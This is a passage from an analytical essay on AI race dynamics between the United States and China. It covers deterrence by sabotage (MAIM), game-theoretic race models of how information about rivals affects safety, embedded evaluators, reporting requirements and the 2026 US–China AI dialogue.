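Arnold thinks they cannot. Besides the two errors already described, he points out that many companies are developing AI at many sites, which makes their overall progress hard to follow. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who can monitor a rival's research can also steal it. Arnold fears that each side, unsure how far the other has got and expecting to be attacked, would see an advantage in attacking first.

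MIRI objects that governments could not tell when a rival had crossed the line. If AI gradually takes over more of the research, no particular day would justify an attack, and a developer could keep advancing in small steps. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect.

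MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If MIRI is right, governments should demand stronger evidence before they attack, because an attack would achieve less.

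Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, argue that a state has little reason to give up its project, because it would lose "essentially the same" as if the project were sabotaged (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). The RAND researchers also warn that poor intelligence could lead a government to attack too early.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of mistaken attacks comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. In their view, discussing the escalation ladder in advance and starting with its milder steps would make such attacks less likely. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Even a state that refused to stop would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down.

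They are right that governments would worry about their rivals' progress whether or not anyone had named the policy. But planning for sabotage could still make estimates worse. Arnold notes that a state fearing sabotage might spread false information to make its progress look slower. A more credible threat would strengthen this motive and make it harder to tell a harmless project from a dangerous one.

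Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice if the grid went down, even if they disagreed about how to respond, while governments might not agree on whether a recursion was under way.

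MIRI would draw the line earlier, for example at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Governments could monitor those much more easily and would probably miss fewer dangerous projects. But they would also stop many harmless ones, because the same chips run ordinary services.

Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He breaks the argument into three steps, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

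| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70 percent |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | About 60 percent |
| If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60 percent |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, but they show where estimates of a rival's progress matter. Delaney thinks China would have time to respond if superintelligence arrived months or years after the first automated research. If it arrived much sooner, China might notice too late, and if it arrived much later, the United States might never gain a decisive lead.

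Acting too late may be the more likely error between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war if it became clear that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A false report of rapid self-improvement would therefore be especially dangerous.

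### Does better information lower the danger?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which accurate information about rivals can make a race more dangerous.

In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

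A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster. A higher *μ* means differences in capability matter more relative to what a team can gain by cutting safety.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

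| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |

Making both teams' capabilities public is dangerous when it reveals a close race, because the leader then bases its caution on the size of its lead. With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and accepts a 20 percent chance of disaster. If it is ahead by only 0.1, it accepts a 90 percent chance, because any more caution would let the other team overtake it.

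When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win even if it is careful. Weak teams take big risks, but they win only if the other team is even weaker. This makes private information safer than public information in the first two rows of the table. In the last row, capabilities are low enough that even the winner is often weak, so public information is safer.

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but companies that constantly test their own models can't be completely ignorant, so the useful comparison for them is between private and public information.

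Emery-Xu and colleagues change an assumption that matters a great deal to that comparison. In the earlier model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In theirs, two states compete, and a lead only improves the odds. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, about 77 percent if *m* is 6, and almost 100 percent if *m* is 30.

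They find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, because cutting safety then gains a state little even in a close race. In the example they plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, rises above about 6.

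They also consider races in which even the loser can cause a disaster, for instance because both sides run risky tests along the way. The more the loser's safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes. This version probably fits AI better, since several companies train and use powerful systems at the same time.

A lead in AI does not look very decisive in 2026, because companies often overtake one another and copy each other's methods within months. Under the later model, this suggests that sharing information about capability would do more good than harm. That could change if automated research let a small lead grow rapidly, because companies that learned they were nearly level would then have a strong reason to cut back on safety.

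Neither model directly covers the errors in the weapons cases. Players in both models may lack information, but they know exactly how likely each possibility is, and none is confidently wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate private information, but the Americans' problem was that they falsely believed they were far behind. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. Correct information earlier would have removed that reason to hurry, but it might not have stopped the buildup, since the American arsenal still grew to more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965.

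### Evaluators, confidential reports and diplomacy

METR's 2026 study inside Anthropic shows that embedded evaluators can help correct both errors. It estimated a speedup that was far smaller than some employees' reports suggested, but still substantial.

But evaluators can examine only the companies that let them in. A company hiding a speedup could refuse, so evaluators are better at clearing companies of false suspicion than at finding a secret program. If nearly every leading developer accepted evaluators, a refusal would become more suspicious, because an innocent company would have less reason to refuse. Readers also have to trust the evaluators without seeing their best evidence, which the company has removed.

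Confidential reports to a government could make it less likely to underestimate companies in its own country, but would do little to help it judge foreign developers. Keeping the reports confidential would also avoid telling competitors how close the race is, which the race models suggest can be dangerous.

The United States briefly had such a requirement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that President Biden's 2023 executive order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers had to tell the government about plans to train such models and share the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order did not require any particular test, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

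Even if the order had survived, it could have missed a speedup that came from better algorithms or from heavier use of an existing model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends broader reporting triggers for a government-run AI project. Its technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and whenever "effective compute" rose by a set amount. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power, so this trigger could catch some of the progress that a count of chips would miss. A government could ask private companies for similar reports, along with measures of how much of their research AI is doing.

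The talks between the United States and China have had more limited aims. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose at the time as keeping AI models away from nonstate actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In September the two governments agreed on a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

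On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen during the summit of 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

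The incident channel could sometimes keep one country from overestimating the other's hostile intent. If a Chinese AI system broke into American computers by accident, a quick explanation might persuade American officials that the break-in was not an attack. Shared testing methods could also make each side's claims about its models easier to compare. But nothing Bessent described would require either country to reveal how fast its developers were progressing or what they were doing with unreleased models, so the dialogue is more likely to prevent a false alarm than to expose a hidden speedup.
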